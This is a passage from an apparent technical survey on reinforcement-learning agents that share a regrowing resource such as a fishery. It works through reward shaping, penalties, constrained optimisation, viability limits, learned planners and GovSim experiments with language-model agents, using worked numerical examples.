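Without the cap of 50, if b is greater than 1, leaving a unit always earns more reward than taking it, so the stock stays full but the group never harvests. In the fishery of *Kant-Q*, which has the same numbers as the model pool, agents trained with a team reward learned to ask for almost nothing when they made half of their training choices at random. The lake lasted all 12 months, but each agent caught 2 tons instead of a possible 120.

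A bonus for late harvests works even less well. The sustainability measure from the first section is the average time at which rewards arrive. Suppose a group that does not discount future rewards plays ten rounds and receives its total harvest plus w times this measure. Whatever the value of w, the group empties the stock in round ten. Each round it waits before harvesting reduces its total harvest by 50 units and raises the measure by 0.5. If w is above 100, it therefore waits until round ten and takes all 100 units at once. If w is below 100, it harvests 50 units a round from the start and takes everything in round ten, because this adds 50 units to its harvest and leaves the measure at 5.5.

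The measure also doesn't account for how much agents take in each round. Five agents that take 19 units each in the first round and 1 each in every later round score 5.5, the same as five agents that take 10 each in every round. But the first group's pool never grows beyond 10 units after the first round.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that lack a particular mathematical form.

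### Potential-based shaping

That form is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The designer adds this amount to the reward at every step. Over an episode the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), as long as the discounted potential fades to zero. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

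In the model pool, let Φ be the stock at the start of a round, and let the discount factor γ be 0.4. A group that empties the pool gets 0.4 × 0 − 100 = −100 once. A group that holds back gets 0.4 × 100 − 100 = −60 in every round, which also adds up to −100 after discounting.

| | Harvest | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 83.3 | −100 | −16.7 |
| Emptying the pool | 100 | −100 | 0 |

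Emptying the pool is still better by 16.7 units. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make a group conserve when depletion is optimal.

Potential-based shaping can make learning faster, because an agent that damages the stock gets a lower reward immediately, before harvests fall. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore has the same effect as starting with better estimates, which the agent then corrects through experience.

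Shaping also changes each agent's return by a constant when there are several agents, so a lone raid at γ = 0.8 still beats restraint by 10 units. When γ is above 5/6, both restraint and a general grab are stable, and a good first guess might influence which of them the agents learn. That seems the most promising use of shaping in a commons.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who wants to conserve the stock sometimes wants that change. For example, the added rewards cancel out at the end of an episode only if the final potential is zero. If the designer gives the group a reward of more than 1 for each unit left after the last harvest, up to 50, the group no longer has a reason to empty the pool in the last round of an undiscounted game.

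### Charging for a breach

A designer can also subtract a penalty c from the group's reward for every unit by which the remaining stock falls short of 50. Suppose the group at γ = 0.4 takes 51 units instead of 50. The remaining 49 double to 98, so the group can take only 48 in the next round and still leave 50. It gains 1 unit now and loses 2 in the next round, which are worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 now, so its net gain is 0.2. A penalty above 0.2 deters the group from taking the extra unit.

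Emptying the pool gains 16.7 units and leaves the stock 50 short. The penalty needed to deter this depends on how often the group incurs it.

| Breach at γ = 0.4 | Gain | Missing units, discounted | Charge that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit too many, repaired next round | 0.2 | 1 | Above 0.2 |
| Emptying the pool, one payment | 16.7 | 50 | Above 0.33 |
| Emptying the pool, payment every round | 16.7 | 83.3 | Above 0.2 |

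If the simulation stops when the pool collapses, the group pays the charge only once. At a charge of 0.25, the group would then never overharvest by one unit, but it would empty the pool, which would net it 100 − 12.5 = 87.5 units. A designer who tested only small breaches would wrongly conclude that the charge worked.

Agents that count only their own harvest need a higher charge. At γ = 0.4, an agent that raids the pool while the others hold back gains 43.3 units. If it alone is charged for the 50 missing units, the charge must exceed 0.87 per unit to deter it. If the charge is split equally among all five agents, it must exceed 4.33 per unit. Splitting the charge also doesn't stop agents from raiding out of fear, since an agent that expects another to empty the pool will be charged its share whether or not it joins in.

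In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied penalties for a single controller in an environment without randomness. They proved that a finite penalty is enough to make the controller avoid failure whenever it can, provided that failure follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable. The controller then also performs as well as any safe controller could, and increasing the penalty does not change this.

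The required penalty depends on discounting and on the delay before failure. In the pool, a lump-sum penalty for collapse must exceed 16.7 if the group receives it immediately, but 16.7/0.4⁵, or about 1,630, if the collapse and the penalty come five rounds after the harvest that caused them. Massiani and his co-authors warn that short-sighted agents can need extremely large penalties, which in practice can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems. The exact threshold is often impossible to compute, so the designer has to guess.

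### A multiplier that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process avoids guessing the charge. The designer states a limit and lets the training procedure find the price. Let rₜ be the reward at step t and cₜ a cost that measures violations, such as 1 in the round when the pool collapses and 0 otherwise. The problem is to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the violation the designer will accept. Writing R for the first expectation and C for the second, the learner maximises

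R − λ(C − d)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of a violation. After each policy update, the procedure sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

with a small step size η. The price rises while the agents exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a small test in which a single producer chooses between dirty and clean energy under a carbon budget. An ordinary learner earned 257.8 but broke the budget, while a learner with a multiplier, which settled at 1.40, stayed within the budget and earned 178.4. The second learner found a deterministic approximation of the exact optimum, which chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one state.

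That randomness is a risk for anyone who wants to protect a stock, because the limit applies to an expectation. Massiani and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 where the optimal policy takes the failing action with probability 0.1. In the model pool at γ = 0.4, suppose the limit d is 0.05. The group does best by reaching this limit, for example by emptying the pool in the first round with a probability of 5 per cent. Discounting makes later collapses count for less. Emptying the pool in the fourth round with a probability of 78 per cent is equally good for the group and also meets the limit, because 0.78 × 0.4³ is just under 0.05. Even certain collapse in the fifth round would be within the limit, since it would count as only 0.026.

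Averages over time or across episodes have a similar weakness. If the designer requires an average of 45 units left in the pool, the group can meet this requirement by emptying one pool in ten and leaving 50 units in each of the others. *Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (2026), which concerns radio capacity, replaces a limit at every step with a long-run average because this is easier to train on. That may be harmless for a radio channel, which is available again a moment later, but a collapsed fishery does not recover that quickly.

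The multiplier has another problem when some risk is allowed. At λ = 16.7, emptying the pool and showing restraint are equally good for the group, so the learner may do either. Massiani and colleagues show that, in general, the right multiplier can leave safe and unsafe actions tied in this way. A learner that has found the right multiplier may therefore still be needlessly cautious or fail every time.

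Setting d to zero removes the tie, because any λ above 16.7 then makes restraint strictly better. But since violations are never negative, λ can then never fall, and it rises only when agents cause a collapse. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that multi-agent methods of this type perform poorly when they allow no violations.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained several agents under an explicit limit on a stock that regrows. The nearest work is on other resources. *CH-MARL* (2025) applies multipliers to shipping, where several agents share one emissions cap, and also addresses fairness between them. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) also sets a single limit for the whole group, but it assumes that one agent's actions do not affect another's state.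 That assumption fails for a shared stock, because what one agent takes changes what is left for the others.

### Keeping the stock where it can be maintained

A hard limit forbids harvests that would put the stock at risk, whatever the agents would gain from them. These harvests are difficult to identify, because a stock can look healthy when its decline is already unavoidable.

Viability theory, developed by Aubin and his collaborators, deals with this problem. The designer first describes the acceptable conditions. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) defines the viability kernel as the set of starting states from which the system can be kept within those conditions forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) adds the set of permitted actions, those that lead from one state in the kernel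 to another.

Suppose the group in the model pool must catch at least h units every round and must never let the pool collapse. If the pool holds x units and the group takes h, the rest doubles to 2(x − h), which is at least x only if x is at least 2h. The kernel therefore contains every stock from 2h to 100, and from a stock of x in that range the group may take anything between h and x − h.

| Least acceptable catch per round | Smallest stock in the kernel | Largest permitted catch from a full pool |
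|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 95 |
| 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | None | None |

With a required catch of 40, a pool of 70 units is already outside the kernel. It falls to 60 and then to 40, and the third harvest empties it. The group can recover by catching only 30 for one round, which leaves 40 units to double to 80. In the last row, where five agents need 12 units each to survive, no stock is large enough to sustain that catch.

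*Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) estimates such kernels for more realistic models with limits on both the stock and the catch. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the idea to a lake that farming can pollute. Outside the kernel, even the most severe controls cannot keep both the lake and the farms in an acceptable state.

The limit protects only what the designer specifies. With a required catch of 5, a group at γ = 0.4 takes 95 units in the first round and 5 in each later round, which is worth 98.3. The group never breaks the rule, but it keeps the pool at a tenth of its capacity.

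A designer can enforce a limit during training with a shield, a program that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a shield can in theory prevent every violation, but that it needs a model of the environment, a known safe set or a supervisor. With several agents, one shield can check their joint action, or each agent can have its own shield.

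The survey suggests using a shield early in training and gradually lifting it as the agents learn safe behaviour. That makes sense if the agents' reward also favours safety. At γ = 0.4, the group would empty the pool as soon as the shield was gone, because the shield restricts the agents' actions without changing their rewards. Kittel and colleagues distinguish states that remain acceptable without management from states that need it permanently, and a pool shared by such a group is never in the first kind of state.

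When growth is uncertain, a limit that protects the stock has to allow a smaller catch. If the stock might grow by only half in a bad round, the group has to leave 67 units to be sure of starting the next round with 100, so the catch it can guarantee falls from 50 to 33. Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012) worked out in *Playing games against nature* how a single manager should harvest if growth is always as bad as it could be. When every harvest also has a fixed cost, the best rule under their assumptions is to wait until the stock passes a threshold and then harvest it down to a lower level. For Pacific halibut, this implies closing the fishery periodically instead of following the usual policy of a catch every year. However, the manager has to know the exact size of the stock to use the rule.

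### Who gets the permitted harvest

A floor of 50 lets five agents take a total of 50 units from a full pool, but it does not specify how to divide them. If the rule is first come, first served, the fastest agent may get everything. If the designer instead cuts all requests in proportion, an agent can get more by exaggerating its request. An agent that asks for 100 units while four others ask for 10 each gets about 36, and the others get fewer than 4 each.

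Agents that protect the stock without a formal limit may still share it unequally. In the *Kant-Q* fishery, agents in the team whose lake survived with unequal catches took more than an equal sustainable share in 16 per cent of cases. In the Harvest game of *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, two of the four agents start near the apples and two start farther away. Training on the group's reward left the nearer pair with higher returns, and a limit on the total harvest would not have helped the farther pair. The fairness-aware method brought all four agents to similar returns.

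Individual quotas of 10 units are enough to protect the stock in the model pool. They also remove the fear motive, because no agent can take another's share. Agents could instead take turns, each harvesting all 50 units every fifth round. Patient agents would receive nearly equal discounted totals. At γ = 0.99, the first agent in line gets 1,020 and the last gets 980. At γ = 0.4, the first gets 50.5 and the last only 1.3, so the designer would at least have to draw lots for the order.

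The designer can also maximise a welfare function within the limit. Nash welfare and maximin both give identical agents 10 units each, but if the group includes the clumsy agent from the earlier sections, they give different allocations again.

Someone also has to choose the limit and answer for it. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, discuss a learning system that sets fishing quotas and has the total harvest as its reward. They ask who is responsible if the stock collapses, or if the quotas benefit one user at another's expense without this showing in the reward. (Planners that learn to set shares or prices are the subject of the next section.)

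### Turns that agents learn by themselves

Agents may also learn to take turns without quotas if they have something to coordinate on. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested this in a simulated fishery. Each of N agents chooses an effort between 0 and a maximum e. If E is the total effort and s the stock, the catch is

H = sE/(2K)

as long as s is at most 2K and the catch does not exceed the stock. K is the level at which an unfished stock settles. Each agent receives a part of the catch in proportion to its effort. The stock left over, x = s − H, then grows to

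x · exp(r(1 − x/K))

where r is the growth rate. The same effort catches fewer fish as the stock shrinks, so overfishing reduces the agents' income before the stock is gone.

Two values of K show how hard a fishery is to preserve. If all agents always fish at maximum effort, a fraction Ne/(2K) of the stock goes in each step. A small stock multiplies by eʳ (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718), so it can recover only if

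(1 − Ne/(2K)) · exp(r) > 1

Solving for K gives the limit of sustainable harvesting, N · e · exp(r)/(2(exp(r) − 1)), where e is again the maximum effort. When K is above this limit, agents cannot destroy the stock even if they all harvest at maximum effort. When K is at or below the limit of immediate depletion, N · e/2, agents harvesting at maximum effort take every fish in a single step. With r = 1 and a maximum effort of 1, the two limits are about 0.79N and 0.5N.

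The researchers trained groups of 2 to 64 agents with PPO, each on its own catch and with γ = 0.99. An agent saw only its last effort, its last reward and, in half of the comparison, a common signal. The signal was a number that ran through a fixed cycle, like the days of the week, and had no connection with the fish. An episode ended after 500 steps or when the stock was practically gone. These are some of the averages over eight runs, with K as a multiple of the limit of sustainable harvesting:

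| Agents and K | Steps without signal | Steps with signal | Total catch without signal | Total catch with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents, 0.4 | 11 | 491 | 5 | 160 |
| 16 agents, 0.6 | 500 | 496 | 176 | 158 |
| 32 agents, 0.7 | 71 | 500 | 34 | 197 |
| 64 agents, 0.9 | 53 | 500 | 101 | 1,517 |
| 64 agents, 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 297 | 5,351 |

On average, the signal widened the range of fisheries that agents could sustain by 46 per cent and raised the total catch by 258 per cent. Much of the second figure comes from a few settings where groups without the signal collapsed almost at once. The signal helped most when fish were scarce, and in some settings, such as the one with 16 agents above, it produced no clear gain. In the last row, the stock survives either way, but the agents with the signal catch 18 times as much because they keep the stock larger.

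The signal let agents take turns fishing. In one group of four, two agents fished on the signal's first and third values and the other two on its second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40 per cent effort. Two agents with a three-value signal took turns on two of the values and mostly rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

The signal did not noticeably improve fairness, because fairness was already high. The Jain index of fairness is (Σxᵢ)²/(N Σxᵢ²), where xᵢ is agent i's share and N is the number of agents, and it equals 1 when all shares are equal. It was at least 0.97 in every setting, with or without the signal. The agents were identical and could not drive one another away, so none could hold a territory as agents can in Commons Harvest.

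The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Danassis and his co-authors found no sustainable policy with another algorithm, DDPG, whether or not agents had the signal. They suspect that PPO helped because it limits the size of each policy change. In Commons Harvest, though, Caftory and colleagues' agents failed to harvest sustainably even with PPO. The fishery may be easier to learn because catches fall gradually, but no one has tested the two games side by side.

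A shared source of randomness also helped in the *Kant-Q* fishery. The algorithm learns only when all agents choose the same action. When five agents explored independently, this happened so rarely that the lake lasted 5.4 months on average and each agent caught 50 tons. The full catches described earlier depended on a common random seed for exploration, which worked for 200 agents as well as for five. However, the agents cannot detect or punish a participant that ignores the arrangement, so a fleet with a defector would still need an enforced limit.

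## Giving the welfare objective to a planner that sets shares or prices

The methods described so far change the agents' rewards or forbid some harvests. A designer can also leave the agents self-interested and train a separate planner to maximize the welfare function. The planner sets each agent's share of the resource or the price of each unit, but does not harvest. The agents learn to maximize their own rewards under those terms.

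### The two-level problem

A planner cannot choose a rule just by looking at how the agents behave now, because a new rule changes what they learn. Let φ be the rule and θ(φ) the policies that the agents eventually learn under it. The planner has to maximise W(φ, θ(φ)), and a small change in the rule affects welfare in two ways:

dW/dφ = ∂W/∂φ + ∂W/∂θ · dθ/dφ

The first term is the effect while the agents keep their old policies. The second is the effect of what they learn in response.

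Suppose that in the model pool at γ = 0.8, the planner charges an agent τ for every unit it takes beyond 10 in a round. A lone raider then gets 60 − 50τ, compared with 50 for restraint, so any charge above 0.2 deters it. If the charge is 0.3 and the agents have learned restraint, nobody ever pays. With their policies held fixed, abolishing the charge would change nothing, so the first term is zero. But once the charge is gone, the agents learn to raid and the pool collapses. (A charge above 1 would also remove the fear motive, because an agent would then lose on every extra unit it grabbed, even if another agent was about to empty the pool.)

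An exact solution would require retraining all the agents for every rule the planner tries, so researchers take shortcuts, such as training the planner on fixed models of the agents or training the planner and agents together.

### Four players and a manager

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner for groups of four people who share a pool of at most 200 units. In each round, the planner offers each player part of the pool. The player returns some of the offer and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, so

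next pool = min(200, pool − offers + 1.4 × returns)

An empty pool never recovers. If the planner hands out the whole pool, the group must return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71 per cent, to maintain its size. When the pool is full, this means the group can keep 57 units a round. Players cannot take from the pool themselves, so a player who gets no offer has nothing to return.

The researchers compared the planner with simple rules that hand out the whole pool:

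offer to player i = w × pool/4 + (1 − w) × pool × (i's last return / everyone's last returns)

With w = 1, every player gets an equal share. A unit that a player returns becomes 1.4 units in the pool, but only a quarter of that, 0.35 units, comes back to the same player. With w = 0, offers are proportional to returns, and the player gets back all 1.4 units as long as the pool is below its maximum. The proportional rule in effect splits the commons into four private accounts. This makes returning units worthwhile, but a player who returns nothing even once gets no more offers.

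The researchers first recorded 537 games of people playing under various rules. They used these games to train clones, neural networks that predict how much a person will return given the offers, everyone's last returns and the size of the pool. The clones have a memory, so they can react to what happened earlier in a game, but they do not learn from one game to the next. The researchers then trained the planner on groups of four clones. The planner's reward was the total that all players kept over 40 rounds, with no term for equality or for the state of the pool.

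In the first experiment with new participants, 40 groups played under each rule.

| Rule | Total earnings | Gini coefficient | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5%, all with four active players |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | Low | About 0.1 | 30%, all with four active players |
| Proportional (w = 0) | Higher | Just under 0.4 | 60%, none with four active players |
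| Learned planner | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65%, many with four active players |

The paper reports that four players were active in 55 per cent of the surviving games under the learned planner. However, 26 games survived, and 55 per cent of 26 is not a whole number, so the figure may refer to all 40 games. Under either reading, the planner kept far more people in the game than the proportional rule did.

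But it did not keep the pool alive significantly longer, so an evaluation based only on the resource's survival would have shown little difference between the two. The low inequality under the equal rule does not count in its favor, because most of those groups soon had nothing left to divide.

### Why a planner rewarded for the total shared

The limit on the pool gives the planner a reason to share when the pool is full. While the pool is low, every returned unit adds 1.4 units to it, so the planner does best by favouring players who return a lot. Once returns are large enough to refill the pool, any further growth is lost. The total then rises by the same amount whichever player keeps a unit instead of returning it.

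The lone survivors under the proportional rule wasted growth in this way. In simulations reported in the supplement to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), a single remaining player tended to return more than the pool needed. For example, a player who receives all 200 units and returns 80 per cent refills the pool but keeps only 40 units, when they could safely have kept 57. With four active players, the learned planner brought the share returned close to the ideal 71 per cent.

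In another simulation, the planner was given false figures for the pool. When the figure was 90 per cent too low, its offers were about as unequal as the proportional rule's, and when the figure was too high, it shared more equally. The planner was also more lenient than the proportional rule towards players who returned little. It typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer, which gave them the means to contribute again.

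So the planner shared because sharing raised the total. Among the human games that lasted all 40 rounds, groups that earned more were also more equal. But when the researchers added a penalty for inequality to a later planner's reward, the simulated total fell as the penalty grew, because the planner had already shared as much as was useful for the total. In the model pool, where every division of 50 units gives the same total, rewarding a planner only for the total would not favor equal shares.

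### A one-line substitute

Koster and colleagues then looked for a simple rule that would do the same job. They kept the formula for the hand-designed rules but let the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

w = (pool/200)²²

The exponent, chosen because it gave the highest total with the clones, makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
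|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

With a lower exponent, excluded players would come back sooner but receive offers too small for them to take part properly. Players could return only whole units, so an offer below 1 could not help rebuild the pool.

In a second experiment, groups earned more under the simple rule and the learned planner than under the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the first two. The simple rule was the most equal of the three. The researchers then trained new clones on all the games collected so far and a new planner on those clones. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per condition, the new planner produced higher total earnings than the simple rule but was again less equal.

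Players preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison was not quite even, because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but described only the learned planner's goal. Some of the preference may therefore be for having an explanation, which is still an advantage of a rule short enough to explain. (Rules that language models write or evolve are a matter for the next section.)

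### Learned prices in a fishery

A planner can also influence harvests through prices. In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) trained a planner and eight harvesters at the same time, all with PPO. The harvesters fish four stocks, which grow by the same equations as in the common-signal fishery of the previous section, and sell their catch to buyers with limited budgets. At each step, the planner sets a price for each kind of fish. Each harvester sees only the last prices and its own last effort and revenue. Danassis and colleagues point out that Zheng and others had earlier trained a planner to set taxes, but with resources that could not run out permanently.

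The benchmark is the market equilibrium, where the buyers spend their whole budgets and all the fish are sold. In this kind of market, the equilibrium maximises the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. This sum is a version of Nash welfare, so the equilibrium is already good for the buyers, but the sum does not include the fish left in the water.

The researchers also prove that equilibrium prices can lead a single owner who harvests optimally to fish at full effort until the stock is gone, much like Clark's fishery owner. The proof doesn't show that such a collapse is common, because it relies on a demanding condition. In their example, the buyers' combined budget in the first month has to be more than 47 times that of any later month.

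The planner's reward is

w_h × (average revenue per harvester) + w_b × (average utility per buyer) + w_s × (stock term) + w_f × (fairness index)

The stock term is zero if every stock is at or above its natural level. Otherwise it is minus the largest shortfall, so only the most depleted stock counts, as in maximin. The table gives percentage changes from the market equilibrium in a fairly plentiful fishery. A negative number in the last column means the shortfall shrank.

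| What the planner maximises | Harvesters' revenue | Buyers' utility | Shortfall of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms, equal weights | −7 | −7 | −15 |
| Harvesters' revenue | −2 | −25 | −3 |
| Buyers' utility | −73 | +15 | −11 |
| Stock | −31 | +1 | −22 |
| Fairness | −34 | +3 | −13 |

Protecting the stock reduced the harvesters' revenue by almost a third but left the buyers no worse off. The planner trained only on fairness reduced the harvesters' revenue even more. It helped the buyers and the stock somewhat but did not make the outcome fairer, because the fairness index was already at least 0.98 out of 1 under every set of prices.

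The planner made more difference when fish were scarce. Each episode lasted up to 500 steps but ended early if any stock died out.

| Prices set by | Average stock, as a share of its natural level | Episodes in which a stock died out | Shortest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market equilibrium | 2.7% | 9.8% | 48 steps |
| Planner, equal weights | 17.9% | 4.6% | 180 steps |
| Planner, stock only | 36.7% | 2.2% | 258 steps |

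Even the best of these planners kept the stock well below its natural level, and none ruled out collapse. A planner that weighs the stock against other goals, or learns imperfectly, cannot replace a hard limit.

The interventions were also large. In the plentiful fishery, the equal-weight planner's prices differed from equilibrium prices by 170 to 437 per cent on average, and about 14 per cent of the catch went unsold. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from equilibrium prices, the difference fell to between 17 and 20 per cent. They conclude that the penalty does not significantly affect the original objectives, and suggest that such a "nudge" might be a realistic way to use the method. But in their results the penalty raised the stock's shortfall from 28.7 to 33.6 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent under market prices, so it removed nearly all of the planner's improvement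 to the stock.

### Many small pools on a network

Resources often come in overlapping local pools, so some people have access to more of them than others. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated 50 individuals on a network. Each is the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, the contributions grow by 50 per cent up to a limit, and the planner divides each pool among its members.

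An individual with d neighbours needs at least d + 1 units to cooperate, so it may become too poor to do so. Individuals don't plan ahead, but they occasionally copy a neighbour, and are more likely to if the neighbour's last payoff was higher.

Equal division of each pool reduced both cooperation and resources to nearly zero. Under proportional division, about half the population cooperated, but the Gini coefficient of resources was about 0.65, because defectors received nothing and soon had too few resources to cooperate. The learned planner, whose reward was the population's average resources, brought cooperation to nearly 100 per cent in 200-step runs on networks with a few highly connected members, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Most of that inequality comes from the network, because well-connected individuals belong to more pools. The coefficient would be about 0.28 even if everyone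 cooperated and every pool were divided equally.

The two-level problem can make this planner hard to train, because a few bad divisions early in a run can make cooperation collapse and leave the planner little to learn from. In eight training runs without help, cooperation ended at 5 per cent on average. Oin and colleagues therefore had the planner begin by imitating hand-designed rules. With the equal and proportional rules as teachers, cooperation reached 61 per cent. Most runs succeeded only when they added a third teacher, adapted from the pool-dependent rule by Koster and colleagues, which gave the planner a good rule to improve on. Seven out of eight runs then succeeded, and cooperation averaged 94 per cent.

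The researchers then approximated the planner with a mixture of three rules: divide the pool equally, divide it in proportion to contributions, or give it to the individual at its centre. The weight on each rule depends on the local level of resources and on how many neighbours the central individual has. Proportional division dominates in most pools. Poorly connected individuals sometimes keep more of their own pool, while the pools of highly connected individuals are split more equally.

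On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the planner gives the equal rule about 40 per cent of the weight when local resources are lowest. The planner for human players instead shared least equally when the pool was low. The two probably differ because poverty is harder to escape on the network. An excluded player in the human game could contribute again as soon as the planner made an offer, but an individual on the network has to build up a minimum stock first. The best way to share resources in a shortage therefore depends on how the shortage affects people's ability to contribute.

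### Planners that meet agents they did not train with

A planner may exploit quirks of its simulated agents and fail with real ones. Oin and colleagues' learned planner became unreliable on new networks and in runs of 20,000 steps. On two of the four network types, cooperation rose and then declined, and inequality increased sharply. The mixture of rules that accounts for both resources and connections remained reliable on all four. It also handled changes in growth rate and population size, although the individuals still followed the same copying rule.

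Koster and colleagues answer this objection best, because they tested their planner on people. The clones predicted the results well, including those for the pool-dependent rule, which was not in their training data. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the newer planner but fell under the proportional rule. If people had been learning to exploit the planner, we would expect earnings under it to fall.

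Three games are limited evidence, and the pool-dependent rule can be exploited. Suppose three players always return 80 per cent of their offers. If the fourth does the same, the pool stays full and each player keeps 10 units a round. If the fourth returns nothing, the pool dips and its offers shrink, but the others' returns soon refill the pool and the offers grow again. By the formula, the free rider keeps about 20 units a round on average, while the others keep about 11 each. People may not work this out in 40 rounds, but an agent that trains for thousands of episodes probably would. A designer using such a rule with learning agents should let them train against it first, as the harvesters in the fishery market did with their planner.

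### Information, power and weights

A planner also needs information that agents may not want to give. The planner in the fishery market uses the harvesters' efforts, the stocks, and the buyers' budgets and valuations. Danassis and colleagues tested it with valuations rounded to ten levels, and with random errors of up to 10 per cent in efforts alone or in both efforts and valuations. Welfare fell by at most 4.5 percentage points more than with exact data, and the stock did even better. They did not add errors to the stock figures, which are often uncertain in real fisheries. The false readings in the human game suggest that such errors matter, since a planner that greatly underestimates the pool may cut people off for no reason.

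The planner must also be able to enforce its decisions. In the human game it controls all access to the pool, and in the fishery market a government would have to impose the planner's prices through taxes, subsidies or purchases. Advice alone seems to be a weak substitute for enforcement. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, gave people in a common-pool experiment a default amount to extract. A low default reduced extraction only temporarily, and its effect faded faster than that of a high default.

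Finally, somebody has to choose what the planner maximises. Danassis and colleagues leave the weights to the designer, who can simulate several sets and compare the results. The comparison shows the trade-offs, but the designer still has to decide which to accept. Equal weights are not neutral, because the four terms have different units. Measuring revenue in cents instead of dollars, for example, would make revenue count a hundred times as much.

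Koster and colleagues hope that simple rules drawn from learned planners will inform human policymakers rather than replace them. A policymaker can at least inspect such a rule and reject it. An earlier planner by Koster and colleagues, for a game without a changing pool, maximised the players' votes instead of their earnings. Voting gives the players a say in the objective, but not the people who will depend on the resource later.

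## Language-model agents sharing a resource

The agents in the grid games learn from the rewards they collect while playing. Language models are already trained, mostly on text and on tasks unrelated to these games, and in most experiments they are not trained further. The designer states their objective in words, through an instruction, a role or a set of rules. The designer can still apply a welfare function, for instance by telling each agent to put the group first, or by scoring several sets of rules and keeping the best one. But the model has to interpret the words, and different models may act on the same instruction differently.

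When language-model agents deplete a shared resource, they may have done so because depletion served their objective. They may also have misjudged how the stock would respond, or they may all have wanted to preserve it but failed to agree on how much each should take. A different welfare function helps only if the objective was the problem.

### GovSim

Much of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) with versions about fishing, grazing and pollution. Its standard form uses the same numbers as the model pool. A game lasts up to 12 rounds, and the agents talk between harvests.

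In 2024, Piatti and colleagues found that even the best model they tested sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of games, and that success depended heavily on the agents being able to talk to each other. They attributed most failures to the models not working out how their harvests would affect the group in the long run.

Agents did better when asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. Suppose an agent in the model pool is thinking of taking 15 units when the pool is full. If the other four take 10 each, 45 units remain and grow back to 90, so taking 15 looks harmless. If all five take 15, only 25 remain, the pool grows back to 50, and the next harvest empties it. The question gives each agent a forecast and also steers all of them towards the same harvest, so we can't tell from the improvement whether they had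 been worse at forecasting or at coordinating. The Kant-Q algorithm, described earlier, trains agents on the same assumption that everyone acts alike.

Larger models seem to need the hint less. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the hint.

Models from 2025 and 2026 do better, though not reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, in a GovSim fishery where each of five agents needs 7 units a round to stay in the game. The fishery could yield 50 units a round, and the agents needed 35 in total. Even so, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in only 72.5 per cent of games, and in some of those an agent starved.

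### Selfish and collective instructions

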